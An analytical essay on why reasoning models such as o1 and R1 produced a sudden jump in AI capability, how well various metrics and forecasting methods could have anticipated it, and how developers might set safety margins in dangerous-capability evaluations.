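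Since September 2024, the index has risen steadily by about 14 points a year for reasoning models, compared with 6 for ordinary models. The line for reasoning models started 4.7 points above the line for ordinary models, a lead equal to about nine months of progress at the old rate. By June 2026 it was about 18 points above where the old rate would have led. The initial jump accounts for only about a quarter of that gap, so a forecaster who had foreseen the jump but not the faster rate would have missed most of the gain.

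Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found acceleration on three of four measures. A one-off jump followed by a trend two to three times as fast best described all three, but on any single measure, several smoothly accelerating curves also fitted well. The fourth measure, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. It gives models five attempts to submit working code, without tools, and has only about a year of results from before reasoning models.

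The first reasoning model, o1-preview, was only slightly better than earlier models on longer software tasks. The research organisation METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. In METR's results as compiled by Epoch AI, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a horizon of 19 minutes in June 2024, and o1-preview had one of 22 minutes in September. An updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was not a reasoning model, reached 30 minutes in October. The leap on the AIME was therefore of little use for predicting the size of the change elsewhere.

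### Did the choice of metric create the jump?

Researchers had argued about sudden jumps well before o1. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) summarizes an influential 2023 argument by Schaeffer and colleagues that when larger models suddenly become able to do a task, the cause is often the metric. Exact-match scoring gives no credit until an answer is completely right. A continuous metric, such as the probability the model assigns to the correct answer, would show smooth improvement.

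AIME answers are graded by exact match, so the argument could apply to o1. Suppose each problem takes 50 independent steps that must all be right. GPT-4o's score of 12% then corresponds to 95.8% accuracy per step and o1's 74% to 99.4%, a difference of under four points. The jump looks much smaller on this measure, but the error rate per step still falls about sevenfold, from 4.2% to 0.6%, between two models released within months of each other.

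Comparing odds leads to the same conclusion. Between DeepSeek-V3 and R1-Zero, the odds of a correct AIME answer rose 5.5-fold. In *DeepSeekMath*, reinforcement learning raised the odds of a correct MATH answer only 1.2-fold. The tests differ, but no reasonable rescaling makes the two gains similar.

Snell and colleagues reply to the argument on different grounds. They note that people often care about all-or-nothing outcomes, such as whether a program works, and that smooth metrics can be hard to find. On two standard multiple-choice tests, MMLU and CommonsenseQA, the jump remained even when they scored models by the probability of the correct answer.

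There is a similar dispute about the index. The essay *General capability* compares it to IQ, where going from 115 to 130 need not be the same increase in intelligence as going from 85 to 100. The modelling assumptions determine the size of a point, so an acceleration in points might be partly an artefact of those assumptions. This is a fair objection to any precise rate, including the 14 points a year. It applies less to the AIME results, which are counts of problems solved.

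Schaeffer and colleagues' argument suggests that a smooth curve may have existed, and OpenAI's plot shows o1's accuracy rising gradually during training. The public saw only GPT-4o and then the finished model, so the release schedule could have made gradual progress look like a jump to anyone outside the company. A better metric would not have helped them without access to the runs in between.

### A forecast from December 2023

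In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), published nine months before o1, Davidson, Denain and colleagues predicted that cheap improvements after pretraining would keep making models more capable. They thought minor changes might make a model like GPT-4 much better in certain areas. They also noticed that larger models often benefited more from such techniques, so new techniques might start to work as models grew.

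To compare techniques, they used the compute-equivalent gain. If a model trained with compute C reaches a certain score with the technique, and would have needed compute C′ to reach the same score without it, then:

compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

For example, Cobbe and colleagues found that a 6-billion-parameter model with a verifier to pick its best answer outperformed a 175-billion-parameter model without one. The larger model had taken about 26 times as much compute to train, so the gain was more than 26. Most of the techniques Davidson and colleagues surveyed had a gain above 5, and the fine-tuning they required typically used less than 1% of the compute of the original training.

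One of the techniques was close to RLVR. A model wrote programming puzzles and solutions, a Python interpreter checked the solutions, and the model then trained on those that worked. After this training, which used about 0.04% as much compute as the original training, the smallest model outperformed one that had taken 22 times as much compute to train. The comparison favored the technique, because the models without it had received no fine-tuning for programming and each model had 100 attempts per problem.

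The survey was right about the direction of progress and included an earlier, related method. But it gave no date or size for the next gain, and it did not single this technique out. Davidson and colleagues also had hopes for better tools, fine-tuning data, prompts and agents. Their forecast would have justified expecting some large improvement from post-training in the next few years, but not a jump in competition mathematics in 2024.

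The compute-equivalent gain can also give absurd results when more pretraining hardly improves a score. For Minerva's performance on MATH, the estimated gain was a factor of 1,700 from fine-tuning on mathematical text, and 1.2 million when the model also took a majority vote among its answers. Davidson and colleagues considered some of these figures implausibly high. The same problem would arise on a benchmark where ordinary models barely improve, such as the AIME before o1.

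Nearly a year after o1, Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* applied the measure to reasoning. Epoch AI fitted a curve of benchmark scores against pretraining compute for OpenAI's models, then used it to estimate how much compute an ordinary model would have needed to match o1. On a set of difficult science questions, it would have needed about nine times GPT-4o's compute. Across several tests and pairs of models, the gain ranged from 1 to 100 times, with a central estimate of about 10. The reasoning models had probably used less than 20% more training compute than the ordinary ones.

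By this measure, the gain from reasoning was about as large as the gains from many of the techniques in the 2023 survey. But many of those techniques helped on a narrow set of tasks, while with reasoning only about a tenth of the benchmarks Epoch AI examined showed essentially no improvement.

Epoch AI also compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and attributed the gain about equally to training and to longer thinking. Ord, by contrast, found that most of the newer model's advantage came from length. Some of the gain that Epoch AI credited to training may also have come from length, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor even without its extended thinking mode. Epoch AI's estimate also assumes that the two models share a base, which Anthropic has not clearly confirmed.

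### Fine-tuning as an early warning

Snell and colleagues tried to predict when future models would first be able to do a task. They took models that still scored no better than guessing and fine-tuned them on the task. The fine-tuned models began to improve at a smaller scale than models that had only seen a few examples in the prompt, and more fine-tuning data lowered that scale further. They measured this shift with different amounts of data and used it to estimate how large a model would have to be to succeed without fine-tuning.

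They described performance with a line that is flat and then rises:

performance = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

Here L is the model's pretraining loss, its average error in predicting the next token, which falls as models improve. B is the score from guessing, A is how fast performance rises afterwards, and E is the loss at which it starts to rise. They then fitted E as a function of the number of fine-tuning examples, D:

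E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C

The constants k, α and C come from the fine-tuning runs. Setting D to the small number of examples in a normal prompt gives the prediction for a model without fine-tuning.

In tests on the open OpenLLaMA models, Snell and colleagues fitted the formula to the 3-billion-parameter model and checked it against models with 7 and 13 billion. The predictions were close on all four tasks. How far ahead they could see depended on the task:

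| Task | Extra pretraining compute they could look ahead |
|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 3.9 times |
| CoLA (grammar) | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.9 times |

If a developer increased its pretraining compute fourfold each year, an assumption chosen for illustration, this would amount to about six months to a year of notice. Its compute would grow about two- to fourfold in that time, but if Epoch AI's central estimate is right, reasoning training was worth a tenfold increase all at once.

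More basically, fine-tuning can reveal only what its examples teach. Fine-tuning on the worked solutions that Shao and colleagues used in early 2024 did not indicate what R1 would do. Fine-tuning on R1's own long solutions later gave much better results, but nobody could have run that test before R1 existed.

An evaluator in 2023 could, however, have commissioned mathematics solutions that include backtracking, like Gandhi and colleagues' Countdown examples, fine-tuned a model on them, and then given it a short reinforcement learning run. Whether this would have worked on GPT-4 is unknown, but it would have tested directly whether reinforcement learning improves a model that has been taught to backtrack.

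Snell and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning on one task may provide little evidence about abilities that require a model to combine many skills, such as those of an agent. They also don't know whether fine-tuning speeds up a change already under way inside the model or brings out an ability it already has.

### What to watch under each explanation

The amounts of notice in the table are rough judgements for someone outside the company, based on what happened between 2023 and 2025.

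| Explanation | Warning sign | Notice | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base-model | Correct answers appear among hundreds of attempts | Weeks, or none for a private model | How much training will add |
| Length | Long answers become affordable | A year or more | Whether models can use the extra tokens |
| Compute | Accuracy climbs along a known training curve | One or two tenfold increases in compute | The start of the curve, and any change of method |
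| Task | Someone builds a reliable verifier for a new kind of problem | Months | Improvement on tasks without a verifier |
| Algorithm | A method that used to fail begins to work | Little or none | Almost everything |

For the base-model explanation, the obvious test is to have a model answer each problem many times before any reinforcement learning. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average will almost always fail if it gets only one. Its chance of solving the problem at least once is only 3% in 32 attempts, but 63% in 1,000. Making 1,000 attempts at each of the 30 AIME problems from one year would take 30,000 answers, far fewer than the 5.3 million in R1-Zero's training.

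Bansal and colleagues offer some support for this test. On both GSM8K and MATH, their models with higher pass@k before reinforcement learning generally had higher pass@k after it. They suggest using pass@k, which takes little compute to measure, as an indicator of whether training will help.

However, their plot relates one score to another, while a jump is a difference between scores. If training added five points to every model, scores before and after training would correlate perfectly, but the earlier scores would not show which model was about to jump. Bansal and colleagues' larger model started higher than their small one but gained no more, and one of Wang and colleagues' versions of Llama overtook another that had started higher. A forecaster would need to check how well a model reasons as well as how often it is right.

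Outsiders would also have had very little time to run the test. DeepSeek-V3-Base solved 15.6% of AIME problems with single answers before reinforcement learning, which would have been a strong signal. But Epoch AI dates DeepSeek-V3 to 26 December 2024 and R1 to 20 January 2025, only 25 days later. OpenAI has never released o1's base model, so outsiders could not have tested it at all.

Under the length explanation, the price of generated text can be used to predict a jump earlier, but much less precisely. A tenfold fall from GPT-4's 2023 price would cut the estimated cost of R1-Zero's answers from about $5 million to $500,000, which many more groups could afford. But prices fall gradually, and nothing shows when long reasoning becomes worthwhile.

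Giving an existing model more tokens would have been a misleading test in 2024. GPT-4o hardly improved when DeepSeek combined 16 of its answers. A forecaster who ran that test before o1 would have concluded that extra tokens were of little use, when the model hadn't learned to use them.

The compute explanation allows the most precise forecasts, as long as the method stays the same. Khatri and colleagues predicted the second half of a very long training run from the first half. Snell and colleagues could predict abilities that had not yet appeared only up to four times as much compute ahead. They note that OpenAI has predicted performance up to 1,000 times as much compute ahead on tasks where a model has already begun to improve. Forecasts of this kind become possible only after the jump has started.

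If cheap growth in reinforcement learning drove the faster trend, progress should have slowed from about mid-2025, when by Ord's account that growth became expensive. The index shows no such slowdown. Its best score rose about 14.8 points a year from o1-mini to GPT-5 in August 2025, and about 14.9 points a year from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Either the cost mattered less than Ord expected, or better base models, tasks and algorithms made up for it.

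The straight line implies a score of about 170 at the start of 2027, with a 90% interval from 166 to 176. This kind of forecast is useful for planning, but a new method could make it wrong, as o1 would have done to a forecast made in June 2024.

If the task explanation is right, forecasters should look for new verifiers. According to Epoch AI, the three measures that sped up are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers and companies have worked hardest. A company that builds a reliable verifier for legal work or laboratory planning may therefore be months away from a large improvement in that field.

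The benchmarks that improved only partly follow this rule. Reasoning models gained little at writing fiction, which is hard to score, and at guessing where a photograph was taken. But Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* lists exceptions, such as a test of creative, open-ended answers on which o1 beat GPT-4.5, a larger non-reasoning model. Epoch AI concludes that it is still hard to predict how much reasoning will help on a particular benchmark. Benchmarks also tend to consist of problems that are easy to check, so their average probably overstates the gains in ordinary work.

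Algorithmic improvements give the least warning, because one small correction can release ability that a model already has. Davidson and colleagues describe six changes that the developers of AlphaCode, a programming model from 2022, added one at a time. Three barely changed or slightly lowered the share of problems solved. Another, which told the model during training whether each example solution was correct, raised the share from 6.8% to 10.6%. An outsider could not have known in advance that this change would matter more than the others. Khatri and colleagues' precision fix is a later example of a small correction like this.

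Small experiments can catch some algorithmic improvements early. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* distinguishes improvements that help at every scale from those that need a lot of compute to show a benefit. Layer normalization, which keeps the signals inside a network within a steady range, sped up small networks in 2016 and is still used. Small experiments would miss a method that helps only large models or only long runs. Developers could periodically retry failed methods on new models, but outsiders usually don't know which methods failed.

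### Leaving a margin after an evaluation

Developers test new models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a weapon, before deciding how to release them. If later training can add as much as it did in 2024, a model that passes today may not remain safe. Davidson and colleagues recommend testing models with the best available post-training techniques and treating the result as a lower bound. They also propose a safety buffer, in which protective measures start below the level of ability considered dangerous.

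Anthropic's 2023 framework, for example, counted a task as passed if the model succeeded 10% of the time, and considered the threshold reached if the model passed at least half the tasks. This gives some protection against sudden jumps, because a model with a 10% success rate already produces plenty of correct answers for reinforcement learning to reward.

But training can start from much lower rates. Bansal and colleagues' model went from about 2% to 18% on GSM8K in its successful early runs. If its successes had been spread evenly over the problems, training would have taken it from failing every problem by the 10% rule to passing every one. Agashe and colleagues trained a model on an unusual programming language, and it went from solving none of the problems to solving 26%. A margin based on single answers would have missed the potential for both gains, although hundreds of attempts per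 task might have revealed it for the first.

A developer could instead set the margin in compute. It could begin protective measures at a tenth of the pretraining scale at which it expects a dangerous ability to appear, to allow for a gain like Epoch AI's central estimate for reasoning. To cover the upper end of the estimate, it would have to begin at a hundredth. That would probably restrict many harmless models, and the gain from the next technique could still exceed the margin. Retesting a model whenever a new training method appears would be less burdensome than planning for the worst case.

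Davidson and colleagues think developers can manage with smaller buffers if they monitor how customers use a model and step in when someone enhances it dangerously. This works only while the model runs on the developer's own computers. Anyone who downloads a model's parameters can train it further in private, and the cost may be as low as the few thousand dollars that Luo and colleagues spent on DeepScaleR. Rules that apply only to very large training runs would not cover training that small. A developer that publishes its parameters therefore has to set the full buffer before release, and must allow for techniques that nobody has invented yet.
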